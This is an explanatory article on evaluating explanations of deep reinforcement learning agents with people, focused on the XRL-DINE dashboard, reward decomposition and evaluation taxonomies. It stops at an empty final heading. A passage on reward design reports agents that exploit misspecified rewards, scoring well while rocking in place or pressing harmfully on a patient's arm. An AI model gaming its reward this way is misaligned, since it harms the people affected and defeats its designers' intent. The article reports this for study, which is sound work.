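# Human-Grounded Evaluation of Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning: Simplified Tasks and Software Engineers as Participants

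## Why do the decisions of a deep reinforcement learning agent need explaining?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Researchers have trained deep RL agents to play Go and StarCraft, control robots and run communication networks (Cheng, Yu and Xing, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The network outputs a choice, or numbers that lead to one, but no reasons for it. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning therefore build tools that show people why an agent acts as it does. One way to find out whether these tools help is a human-grounded evaluation, which tests them with people, who may be non-experts, on tasks simpler than the real work.

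### How an agent learns

An agent might, for example, manage the rented servers that a web shop runs on. Once a minute it observes the state, which consists of how many servers are running, how many requests are coming in and how long users wait for a page. It then takes one of three actions: it adds a server, removes one or changes nothing. After each action it receives a reward, which is a single number. The shop's engineers wrote the formula for this number, called the reward function, which adds points for fast pages and subtracts points for rent. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy, and the aim of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

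The action with the best immediate reward is often the wrong one. Removing a server saves rent this minute, but if a rush of customers is on the way it costs far more over the next ten. Many agents therefore learn action values. An action value is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action in a given state. Suppose that three servers are running, traffic is rising, and the action values are 40 for adding a server, 31 for leaving things alone and 12 for removing one. The agent picks the largest and adds a server. (Some deep RL methods adjust the policy directly instead. XRL-DINE, the explanation dashboard whose user study comes up later, works only with agents that learn action values.)

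Experience corrects these estimates bit by bit. Q-learning, a standard method, uses this rule, which Saulières gives in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, r is the reward the agent has just received, and the "max" term is the highest action value in the next state, s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later reward counts, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Suppose the agent leaves the servers alone, receives a reward of 2 and arrives in a state whose highest action value is 30. With γ at 0.9, the reward plus the discounted future value is 2 + 27 = 29, slightly below the old estimate of 31. With α at 0.1, the estimate drops to 30.8. Training repeats small corrections like this a very large number of times.

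### Reading a table and reading a network

The simplest way to store action values is in a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. In *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, the preprint on XRL-DINE, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2022) use a textbook exercise called the cliff walk to show what engineers lose when a network replaces the table. The agent has to cross a 4-by-12 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right (R Documentation, *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP*). A cliff lies between the two corners. The agent loses 1 point for every step, or 100 if it steps off the cliff, which also puts it back at the start.

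With four possible moves per square, the table has at most 192 entries, few enough for anyone to check by hand. In the square just above the left end of the cliff, the goal is 11 steps away, so the correct action value for moving right is −11. Moving up or left wastes two steps, which gives −13. Moving down gives −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for the whole walk from the start. A reader who knows nothing about machine learning can see from this row that the agent will go right and has learned to stay out of the cliff. In a neural network, the same knowledge is spread over the weights, the numbers that scale the signals passing through it, and no weight belongs to any particular square or move. Metzger and colleagues compare the two, and only the table plainly shows that the agent avoids the cliff and takes the shortest path.

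An engineer could also get the same table from a network by feeding it all 48 squares in turn and printing the results. This becomes impractical for the problems that lead engineers to use networks in the first place. A table needs a finite list of states, and it treats 500 and 501 requests per second as two unrelated cases, which the agent must learn separately. A network accepts any number and applies what it has learned to similar states. But when there are too many states to list, nobody can print them all or read such a long printout. Metzger and colleagues make a similar point about random forests, which combine many decision trees and which people can read in principle but not in practice once there are too many trees. A printout would also leave out the reasons for a decision. For the web shop, it would show the values 40 and 31, but not why adding a server comes out 9 points ahead.

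### Why engineers need the reasons

Metzger and colleagues study adaptive systems, which are software systems that change their own structure or behaviour while they run. Engineers who program such a system by hand must foresee every state it may meet and the effect of every change it may make, which they mostly can't do. With reinforcement learning, the agent learns how to adapt from live data instead, but someone still has to define the reward function. They must decide, for example, how many points a fast page is worth relative to an hour of server rent. If fast pages earn too few points, the agent will learn to let customers wait, because that maximises the reward as defined.

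Even professionals often write reward functions that don't capture the task they have in mind. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 expert practitioners to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they wanted. For instance, an agent that gets too much reward for being hungry but not thirsty does best to walk to the water and drink for the rest of the episode. Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the experts' habit of scoring each situation by how good it looked, when the learning algorithm adds up the scores over time.

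Engineers usually find a reward function by trying one, looking at the result and trying again. In a survey by the same team, 92% of 24 expert practitioners had designed their latest reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how researchers said they had designed the reward functions in eight publications on self-driving. In all eight cases, they had written down a weighted sum and then adjusted it by hand until the agent drove well enough. Trial and error can work, but it depends on the engineer noticing what is wrong.

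Language models now write reward functions too, and according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), these typically far surpass human-written ones. People still need to check the resulting agents. Two of the paper's authors rated video clips of agents trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Of the 67 policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, earned about as much. Two raters are very few, but rocking in place is clearly not walking. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

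Engineers can spot some faults by watching the agent. Flailing limbs are easy to see, but contact force is hard to judge on video. In the same study, human ratings of whether the agent had completed its task correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 for a set of robot-arm tasks but only 0.36 for the care robot. A force sensor would have caught the contact-force fault without an explanation. Explanations matter more when two different faults produce the same behaviour. If the web shop is slow every evening, the reward function may put too much weight on rent, or the agent may have seen too few evenings to learn how to handle them. Engineers would fix the first fault by changing the reward function and the second by training the agent more. Metzger and colleagues argue that the record of states, actions and rewards is not enough for anyone to work out how an agent of realistic complexity makes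 decisions.

### The main kinds of explanation

When the state is an image, as in a video game, a saliency map highlights the parts of the image that mattered most for the agent's choice. A common way to make one is to blur or cover a small patch, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the whole image.

Reward decomposition splits the reward into reward channels, one per goal, and learns separate action values for each. In the web shop, the 40 points for adding a server might consist of −20 for cost and +60 for user satisfaction, while the 31 points for leaving things alone might consist of −15 and +46. An engineer can then see that the agent accepts 5 points of extra cost for 14 points of extra satisfaction, and can ask whether the shop's owner would make the same trade.

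A summary of behaviour is a short selection from a long record of what the agent did. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for example, uses the action values to find states where the choice of action matters most, and shows each one with the moments before and after it.

Counterfactuals describe what would have had to be different for the agent to act otherwise. For example, with 300 requests per second instead of 500, it would have left the servers unchanged. Counterfactuals are harder to make for images. Saulières reproduces one from the game Ms Pac-Man that is meant to show when the agent would have moved left instead of right, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the picture.

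The saliency map, the decomposed reward and the counterfactual usually explain one action in one state, while the summary describes the policy, the agent's behaviour overall. Saulières counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain a particular sequence of actions. An engineer needs to know which kind of explanation is on the screen, because an accurate account of one decision on a busy Monday reveals little about what the agent does on a quiet Sunday night. A good summary covers both days but may not make clear why the agent acted as it did on either.

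### True to the agent, and useful to a person

Whatever its form, an explanation is supposed to improve someone's mental model of the agent, the picture of how it works that they use to predict what it will do. A mental model can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Suppose an engineer believes that the shop's agent adds servers when traffic rises, but it actually reacts to waiting times. On most days traffic and waiting times rise together, so the engineer's predictions come true. But if a faulty database slows every page down one night when the shop has few visitors, the agent will rent a dozen servers that the engineer didn't expect.

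An explanation can fail by misrepresenting the agent, or by representing it correctly but leaving the person with a wrong idea or none at all. For example, a complete printout of the network's weights represents the agent perfectly but helps nobody understand it. Researchers call an explanation's accuracy to the agent its fidelity. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes fidelity for a saliency map as meaning that the pixels the map marks as most relevant really are the most relevant to the agent's strategy.

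Researchers can measure fidelity without asking people for their opinions. Huber and colleagues did so for five saliency methods on agents that played four Atari games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and made a new saliency map each time. A map that hardly changes cannot have depended much on the learned weights. Noise Sensitivity was designed for deep RL, although Huber and colleagues had to modify it, yet it depended noticeably less on the network's final layer than a closely related method did. In another test, they hid the whole picture and uncovered it about 1% at a time, starting with the pixels that the map ranked highest. The better the map, the faster the network's output for its original action should recover. Cheng and colleagues describe the reverse test, in which researchers remove whatever the explanation marks as critical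 and check whether the agent's performance drops.

Users' opinions can't settle any of this, because people may like a saliency map that is false. Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone might only measure how convincing a map looks. Agreement with human experts doesn't show that a map is accurate either. Earlier researchers compared the chess pieces that a saliency map marked as important with the pieces that strong players named, but this tests whether the map resembles human reasoning, which may differ from the agent's.

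An explanation with high fidelity can still lead people to the wrong conclusion. In the game Breakout, players knock bricks out of a wall with a ball, and good players open a tunnel to reach the top rows. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, show a saliency map that is bright around such a tunnel. When they mirrored the wall, so that the tunnel was on the other side, the bright region did not follow it, which undermines the natural reading that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. The map may still have accurately recorded which pixels moved the network's output in the original picture, even though that reading of it failed. Such readings are rarely tested. In 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents, Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about behaviour, only 3 of which came with further experimental evidence.

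So the two properties need separate tests, and the one that involves people is often missing. Of the 238 works on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières reviewed, 55 included a user study. For XRL-DINE, the test with people is arguably more pressing. XRL-DINE relies on reward decomposition, and the agent chooses its action by adding up the same channel values that the dashboard displays, so a good part of the fidelity is built in. That leaves open whether engineers will read those values correctly.

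## What is a human-grounded evaluation, and how does it differ from testing with experts?

To find out whether engineers read an explanation correctly, researchers must decide whom to test and what task to give them. Ideally, they would watch the tool's intended users work with it. For the web shop, they would need engineers who look after such agents, a reward function with a real fault, and several days for the engineers to look for it. Few research groups can arrange that, so most test something easier. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted the possible tests into three kinds, and researchers still use their names for them.

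### From real work to computed scores

Doshi-Velez and Kim, writing about machine learning in general, argued that researchers had largely judged explanations by the standard of "you'll know it when you see it". Some showed that a system was useful in one application and concluded that people must be able to understand it. Others declared that a type of model, such as a short list of rules, was understandable and then reported how well their algorithm built such models.

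In an application-grounded evaluation, domain experts use the explanation in the real application. For example, doctors use a diagnostic tool to diagnose patients, and the researcher measures how well they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the tool's explanations with ones produced by a human, which is a demanding standard. For the web shop, the human explanation could be a colleague's note on why the agent adds servers at noon. This evaluation gives strong evidence because it tests the tool on its intended task, but it takes a lot of time, money and careful design.

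A human-grounded evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim describe it, can use lay people and simpler tasks as long as the experiments "maintain the essence of the target application". They recommend it for general questions about explanations, such as which kinds people understand best under severe time pressure. In an abstract exercise, the researcher can change only the time limit and hold the difficulty constant, whereas a real server outage combines time pressure with many other difficulties.

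In a functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a measurable property that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as the number of rules in a model, without involving participants. The fidelity tests that Huber and colleagues ran on saliency maps are an example. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the type of model, or the property, helps. They also accept them for methods that are not yet mature, and where experiments on people would be unethical. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is stricter and accepts functionally grounded tests only as an addition to tests with people.

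### Three simple tasks, tried on the web shop

Doshi-Velez and Kim give three example tasks for a human-grounded evaluation. All three can be applied to the web shop's agent, which preferred adding a server (−20 for cost, +60 for user satisfaction) to making no change (−15 and +46).

In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. They might compare a bar chart of these four numbers with a sentence stating that happy customers are currently worth the extra rent. The test is quick, and the researcher doesn't need to know a correct answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim call it a basic test of face validity, or whether something looks right, but a false sentence can look right too. According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), choices like this roughly capture how well an explanation matches people's intuitions but don't truly measure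 whether anyone has understood it.

In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the output. The correct answer is whatever the agent does, even if that is a mistake. Participants therefore score for predicting that the agent will wrongly remove a server during a rush, which makes the task well suited to debugging. With reward decomposition, though, the task can become trivial. If the chart shows the values for the minute they are asked about, participants only have to add −20 and 60, add −15 and 46, and pick the larger sum, which they could do without knowing anything about servers. A better version would show them the charts for several busy evenings and ask what the agent will do on another evening, for which they get the traffic but no chart. To answer, they need a mental model of the agent. Doshi-Velez and Kim also count as forward simulation a test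 in which people have to tell a model's true output from a corrupted one. For the web shop, the researcher could replace one decision in a log with a random one and ask participants to find it.

In counterfactual simulation, participants see the explanation, the input and the output, and say what would have to change for the output to be different. For example, they might have to say how far traffic must fall before the agent leaves the servers alone. The bar chart doesn't help them answer, because it covers a single state, but a counterfactual explanation might contain the answer word for word ("with 300 requests per second instead of 500"). Comparing the two formats with this question is therefore almost certain to favor the counterfactual explanation.

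Doshi-Velez and Kim allow variants of the task, and one of them suits the bar chart much better. An engineer could ask how heavily cost would have to count for the agent to stop preferring the extra server, which is close to a question that someone debugging a reward function would ask. Adding the server loses 5 more points on cost and gains 14 more on satisfaction, so cost would have to count 14/5 = 2.8 times as much as it does now. This is a first estimate, since an agent retrained with the new weight would learn a different policy and therefore different action values.

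### Who takes part, and what they do

The grid below shows how the scheme combines a choice of people with a choice of task, using the web shop as the example.

| | Real task | Simplified task |
|---|---|---|
| Domain experts | Application-grounded: the shop's engineers search for a fault in the reward function | Application-grounded: the same engineers answer short questions about a dashboard |
| Non-experts | No clear place: a programmer who knows nothing about reinforcement learning searches for the fault | Human-grounded: students answer the short questions |

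In the top right cell, even ten multiple-choice questions can count as application-grounded evaluation if domain experts answer them. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples of application-grounded evaluation include an experiment in which domain experts do "a simpler or partial task", which shortens the experiment and makes more experts willing to take part. This is easy to miss because their mottos, "real humans, real tasks" for application-grounded evaluation and "real humans, simplified tasks" for human-grounded evaluation, differ only in the task.

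Later researchers have interpreted the scheme in different ways. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) and Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe its categories by both participants and task, with experts doing real tasks and lay people doing simplified ones. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) distinguishes them by task alone, which would make the engineers' multiple-choice questions human-grounded. Readers who see either label should therefore check who took part and what they did.

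None of the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim list for either kind of evaluation fits non-experts doing a real task. This situation is not unusual, since a small shop may well leave its agent to a programmer who has never studied reinforcement learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention a similar case in passing, a homework-hint system that researchers judge by how well students do on a later test. The students are not experts, but the hints are for them. It might be better to divide participants into intended users and stand-ins. Lay participants are not a compromise when the explanation is meant for lay people, such as applicants whose loans a bank's model has rejected.

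A human-grounded study usually goes from the top left cell to the bottom right in one step, which makes failures hard to interpret. Suppose students answer 80% of the questions about a dashboard correctly, but the shop's engineers get no better at finding faults when they use it. The questions may have left out the hard part of the job, or engineers may use the dashboard differently from students, for example by skipping whatever contradicts their own theory of the fault. To find out which, the researcher could give the engineers the students' questions. If the engineers also score 80%, the questions are more likely to be the problem.

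*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments with users, points out that many studies use public data sets, which may differ from the data in real use. Participants in these experiments also go straight to the decisions, while in real work other steps come first and may affect how people see the explanation.

Metzger and colleagues chose a human-grounded evaluation for the XRL-DINE study. They reasoned that because the tasks were simplified, participants had to know software engineering but did not have to be experts in the fields the study covered. This follows Doshi-Velez and Kim, but it makes the evaluation depend heavily on the tasks.

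### What a simplified task has to keep

Human-grounded evaluation has strong practical advantages over testing with experts. Non-experts are easier to find and cost less, so studies can be larger. One lucky guess changes the result on a question by 20 percentage points with five participants, but by only 2 with 50. The researcher can also control how hard the task is and give everyone the same one, whereas real faults in a reward function vary in how hard they are to find.

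All of this comes with the condition that the simplified task keeps the essence of the application. Doshi-Velez and Kim did not say how to make sure of that. They listed it among the open problems, asking which factors matter when researchers design a simpler task, and suggested some candidates:

- whether the user needs to understand one decision or the model's general behaviour
- which part of the problem nobody has fully specified, and how badly (for the web shop, how much a fast page is worth in rent)
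- how much time the user has
- what the user already knows, which affects how they group information (an engineer may see an evening rush where a student sees three separate curves)

A study can match the application on all of these and still lose something important. The web shop's agent makes a decision every minute, or 1,440 a day. A typical test question would point to one of them and ask why the agent made it. An engineer with a slow shop first has to work out which of the 1,440 to look at. The question keeps the essence of debugging if the hard part is interpreting a decision, but not if it is finding the right one. Only observing engineers doing the real work could show which part is hard.

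Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a systematic way to get such knowledge. Researchers would fill in a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and in each cell a score for how well people did that task with that method. An algorithm would then look for hidden similarities, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like from the ratings of others. Similar tasks could share methods, and cheap experiments could test why they are similar. But, as Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge, every cell requires an evaluation in a real application, and simplified tasks are supposed to avoid that expense. The table would be worth building only if a modest number of these evaluations could support many simplified experiments.

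Doshi-Velez later worked on a less expensive approach with Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, described in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024). They observed that user studies usually compare particular methods, so researchers can't tell why one of them won. Two earlier studies had both used counterfactual simulation but found different methods to be best. The team instead compared properties of explanations, first with simulated users, which are simple computer models of how a person learns and decides, and then with real people.

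The participants predicted a model's output, answered what-if questions about it, and checked whether it had relied on a forbidden feature, such as gender in a loan decision. The explanation's faithfulness to the model mattered for predicting the output and catching forbidden features. Its robustness, meaning that it changed little when the input changed a little, mattered more for the what-if questions. The simulated users had shown the same pattern in advance, although they were best at predicting the decisions of the strongest human participants.

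The best explanation for one simple task may not be the best for another, so a researcher who tests only predictions could choose the wrong explanation for what-if questions. All three tasks are also simplified. Nofshin and colleagues linked properties of explanations to short exercises, which may not resemble anyone's job.

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, blame many contradictory findings on poor descriptions of what participants did, studies without a context, and too little testing with target users. They propose sorting studies by what people analyse, why, and who they are, with separate entries for knowledge of the domain, AI and data analysis. Readers can then see whether a study resembles their own case, but the categories don't specify how much resemblance is enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose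 treating each computed score as a hypothesis and checking, for a specific task, whether a better score goes with better human decisions. The most direct check is to repeat a test in the setting where people will use the tool. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022) did this and reached "drastically different conclusions" from earlier work.

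### Similar agents, no participants

Many researchers who explain the decisions of agents like the web shop's don't test their explanations with people. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) presents EARL, a software library that produces counterfactual explanations. The paper's agent moves bikes between five stations in a simulation of New York's bike-sharing system. It observes 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station and the weather. It loses 100 points each time someone wants a bike and none is available, and 0.01 points for each bike it moves.

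Gajcin and colleagues picked 100 situations in which the choice of action made a large difference and used four methods to produce a counterfactual for each. GANterfactual-RL generates the alternative situation with a neural network. The other three, all versions of a method called RACCER, search through situations that the agent could actually reach. Coverage, the share of situations for which a method found any explanation, was 99% for all four.

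All of RACCER's explanations were plausible, meaning they described a possible situation, compared with 82% of GANterfactual-RL's. An explanation that puts more bikes at a station than it can hold, for example, is implausible. But GANterfactual-RL generated each explanation in less than a millisecond, after more than half a day of training. The RACCER versions took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation but needed no training.

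These figures are useful without any participants. Three minutes is a long time to wait during an outage, and an explanation about an impossible situation could mislead an engineer. Other figures raise questions that only people can answer. GANterfactual-RL's alternative situations differed from the original in 69% of the features on average, or about 26 of the 38. The best RACCER version still changed about 12. It seems hard to tell which of 12 differences changed the agent's decision, but perhaps a bike-sharing manager would see at once that most of them belong together. Gajcin and colleagues note that they did not measure how useful the explanations are to end users, and they call for user studies. They also cite earlier experiments in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of agents. Those experiments are the kind of support that Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for, but they support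 counterfactuals in general and don't show that people learn more from explanations with a higher plausibility score.

Metzger and Laufer, two of the researchers behind XRL-DINE, also used no participants when they and Jone Bartel evaluated Chat4XAI, a chatbot that explains an agent's decisions in plain language. *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems* (2023) gives several arguments for using words instead of charts, including reports that non-technical users understand words better. The researchers evaluated the fidelity and stability of the chatbot's explanations. A common measure of stability, which the benchmark *XRL-Bench* (2024) uses for agents, is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Both properties matter because a chatbot may invent a reason or give a different one each time. But measuring them doesn't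 show whether non-technical users understand the answers, even though helping those users understand was one of the reasons for building a chatbot.

Straub, Sihler and colleagues (2026) found the same mismatch when they reviewed explanation tools for adaptive systems in *Explainability in Self-Adaptive Systems*. They found empirical evaluations of only a few tools, and these evaluations often didn't fit the stated goals, especially when the goal was trust or understanding.

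Some computed tests measure a kind of usefulness. Cheng and colleagues describe one in which researchers retrain an agent with a focus on the steps that an explanation marks as critical, then check how much its performance improves. An improvement shows that those steps were worth working on. But the test doesn't require anyone to understand the explanation, so it provides little evidence about whether explanations on a dashboard would help the people using it.

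Language models may offer something in between. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) repeated a user study comparing counterfactual and causal explanations, with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though some matched the human results more closely than others. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is still an evaluation without humans. It could help researchers drop weak explanations before recruiting participants, but they could confirm that the models answered like people only because they had results from the original study for comparison.

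### How often researchers test with people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest recent figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, searched the titles and abstracts for signs of human testing, and read the 253 papers that came up. They counted 128 that had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of all the papers they found.

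This share is almost certainly an underestimate. The search looked for words such as "user" or "human" next to words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". Metzger and colleagues call their work an "empirical user study" in the abstract, so the search would have missed it. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their estimate were off by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%.

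Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to analyze the papers themselves. Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences, 11% claimed to include a user study. The share was 19% at a computer vision conference and 20% at one on language processing. The language model made some mistakes (its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of 25 checks), and the sample left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. These figures are still more believable than 0.7%, and not far from the 55 in 238 that Saulières counted for reinforcement learning. User studies seem similarly uncommon among the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed. Only 4 had used one to check whether their explanations were correct, while 15 had compared the explanations with expert knowledge.

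Studies with people can also be weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some others relied on two or three domain experts, and many recruited college students, which is a problem when the tool is for pilots or doctors. In many cases, the researchers only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they found the method explainable.

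## What did the XRL-DINE study show its participants and ask them to do?

Metzger and colleagues had participants use the XRL-DINE dashboard to answer eight questions about an agent, each with one correct answer, rather than only asking for their opinions. How much evidence a correct answer provides depends on the system the agent managed, what the dashboard displayed, and how much the questions left for participants to work out.

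### The simulated web application

The agent manages SWIM, a simulated web application that researchers on adaptive systems use as a shared test case, for example in *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (2026). Much like the web shop, SWIM has a load balancer that spreads incoming requests over several web servers, with a database behind them. It closely imitates the timing of a real application but can run faster, so an agent can train on long records of traffic.

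*Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) introduced XRL-DINE and its SWIM agent. The dashboard plots twelve quantities that describe the application's state, including the request rate, the response time, the number of active servers and whether a new server is still starting up. Several of these can take any value within a range, so the action values cannot be stored in a table.

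The agent can take five actions: add a server, remove one, raise the dimmer, lower the dimmer or change nothing. The dimmer is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the share of responses with optional content, such as product recommendations. This content brings in more money but takes more computing power. In *POLARIS* (2025), another project that uses SWIM, a new server takes 60 seconds to start, whereas lowering the dimmer relieves the servers at once.

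The reward has three channels, one for each business goal:

R = 4 · R(user satisfaction) + 2 · R(revenue) + 1 · R(running costs)

User satisfaction depends only on latency, the average time that users wait for a response. The channel's reward is 0.5 for a latency of up to 0.02 (presumably in seconds) and falls linearly to −0.5 at a latency of 1. Beyond that, it falls by only 0.05 per second. Cutting latency from 0.9 to 0.4 seconds therefore raises the reward by about 0.51 before weighting, while cutting it from 6 to 3 seconds raises it by 0.15. An agent trained on this formula has little to gain from speeding up an application that is already very slow.

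Revenue is the number of requests multiplied by what an average response earns:

R(revenue) = τ · a · [d · R_O + (1 − d) · R_M]

Here τ is the length of a time step, a is the rate at which requests arrive, d is the dimmer value, and R_O and R_M are the earnings from a response with and without optional content. If R_O were 1.5 and R_M were 1, a dimmer value of 0.4 would earn an average of 1.2 per request. The running-costs channel is the negative of the rent for all active servers. The agent also loses 0.1 for every action that changes the system, which discourages it from constantly switching back and forth.

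Metzger and colleagues set the reward weights of 4, 2 and 1 by experiment. They mainly wanted to prevent any channel from dominating so strongly that the others had no influence on the agent's choices, and secondarily to stay close to an existing formula for SWIM. A balanced reward suits a demonstration of XRL-DINE because it produces many conflicts between goals, which XRL-DINE displays. But an engineer debugging a reward function may well be dealing with one goal that dominates the rest, a fault the researchers had removed before any participant saw the agent.

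### One decision, split three ways

XRL-DINE combines two earlier techniques, reward decomposition and interestingness elements. Feit and colleagues point out that reward decomposition alone can explain any decision but leaves engineers to find the ones worth explaining. Interestingness elements pick out notable moments from the record of what the agent did, but don't explain why it behaved as it did then. XRL-DINE identifies notable moments within each reward channel and explains them with that channel's action values. DINE stands for "decomposed interestingness element".

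First, the developers train a sub-agent for each channel, a neural network that learns that channel's action values. The main agent takes the action with the highest total across the three. (While it is learning, it also takes a random action now and then, in case there is a better one.)

The dashboard displays these values as stacked columns, with one column per action and one colour per channel. Feit and colleagues call this reward channel dominance. The absolute version uses the sub-agents' values as they are, which makes the chart awkward because some values are negative and their sizes can differ greatly between channels. The relative version subtracts the value of each channel's worst action from that channel's value for every action.

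The table shows the calculation for three of the five actions. The numbers are made up, but they follow the pattern that Feit and colleagues describe for one decision in SWIM. Each cell gives the absolute value and then the relative one.

| Channel | Change nothing | Add a server | Remove a server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 33.1 → 1.6 | 33.0 → 1.5 | 31.5 → 0 |
| Revenue | 12.2 → 0.2 | 12.6 → 0.6 | 12.0 → 0 |
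| Running costs | −14.2 → 0.8 | −15.0 → 0 | −13.8 → 1.2 |
| Total | 31.1 → 2.6 | 30.6 → 2.1 | 29.7 → 1.2 |

The agent changes nothing because that action has the highest total, 31.1. Subtracting the worst values preserves the gaps between actions (changing nothing is still 0.5 ahead of adding a server) and makes them visible in a chart. It also hides whether the agent's predicted results are good or bad overall, so the dashboard offers both versions.

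The relative chart is easy to misread because the largest segment in a column is not necessarily the reason for the decision. In the column for changing nothing, user satisfaction has by far the largest segment, at 1.6, but its segment is almost as large in the column for adding a server. Between these two actions, user satisfaction favours changing nothing by 0.1, running costs favour it by 0.8, and revenue favours adding a server by 0.4. Without running costs, the agent would have added the server. Feit and colleagues found the same in their example, where user satisfaction had the greatest influence on the chosen action but the smaller influence of running costs determined the choice.

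The size of a segment also depends on the channel's worst value, which may belong to an action that the agent never came close to taking. If a fourth action, raising the dimmer, had a user-satisfaction value of 21.5, this would become the channel's new worst value, and the other user-satisfaction segments would all grow by 10. They would then be much larger than the segments for the other goals, even though the choice between adding a server and leaving things alone had not changed.

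### What makes an action "uncertain"

The dashboard also marks some decisions as uncertain actions. According to the preprint, an action is uncertain if its value is "very different" from the values of the alternatives. This sounds backwards, since a big difference would normally mean that the choice was clear.

Feit and colleagues clarify this in their 2022 paper, where they use almost the same sentence but call the action important to a sub-agent and the marker an "Important Interaction". The marker appears only when two conditions hold for the same channel. The sub-agent's action values must be sufficiently unequal, meaning that its goal has a lot at stake, and its best action must differ from the one the main agent took. The marker therefore shows that another action would have served at least one goal much better, so "contested" would be a better word for this than "uncertain".

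The odd name "uncertain" comes from the older technique, which counted an agent as uncertain if it took many different actions in the same state. A trained agent that learns action values almost always takes the action with the highest value, so by this standard it would seem certain in every state. Feit and colleagues therefore measured inequality among the action values instead of among the agent's choices, and they changed the name to "important" because the meaning had changed. Metzger and colleagues kept the new measure but went back to calling it "uncertain".

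In the table, the revenue sub-agent would add a server and the running-costs sub-agent would remove one, so this decision could get two markers. It would get the same two if the user-satisfaction sub-agent valued changing nothing 10 points higher, even though the agent would then be far from choosing any other action. If all three sub-agents preferred the same action only slightly, the agent would be close to indifferent, but the decision would get no marker. A participant who takes "uncertain" in its everyday sense will misjudge the last two cases.

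XRL-DINE also generates a sentence for each marker from a template. For the table, the sentence might read that the agent should add a server to earn revenue, but that making no change is currently more important for user satisfaction. The last slot, here "user satisfaction", is for the goal that dominated the decision. If that means the goal with the largest segment, the sentence omits running costs, even though the agent would have added the server if not for those costs.

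### Peaks, low points and thresholds

The remaining kind of marker, the reward channel extremum, shows where a channel's expected future reward is at a local maximum or minimum. To find one, XRL-DINE predicts the next state for each action the agent could take, then compares the channel's highest action value in the current state with its highest in each predicted state. The channel is at a local maximum if the value is lower in every predicted state, and at a local minimum if it is higher in every one.

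These predictions come from an additional neural network that XRL-DINE trains on the agent's stored experiences, because the agent never learns to predict states. Unlike the dominance chart, the peaks and low points therefore depend on how well this network predicts SWIM's states, so their fidelity is less certain.

Two thresholds control how many markers appear. For extrema, φ sets a minimum difference in value. With φ at 0.1 and a current value of 10, XRL-DINE marks a low point only if every predicted next state is worth at least 10.1. For uncertain actions, ρ sets how unequal a sub-agent's values must be. Feit and colleagues tried different settings of ρ on 62,000 time steps, and the share of marked decisions ranged from almost zero to 100%. Readers can therefore infer little from the number of markers about how often the agent's goals conflict unless they also know the threshold.

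### What the dashboard shows during a rise in traffic

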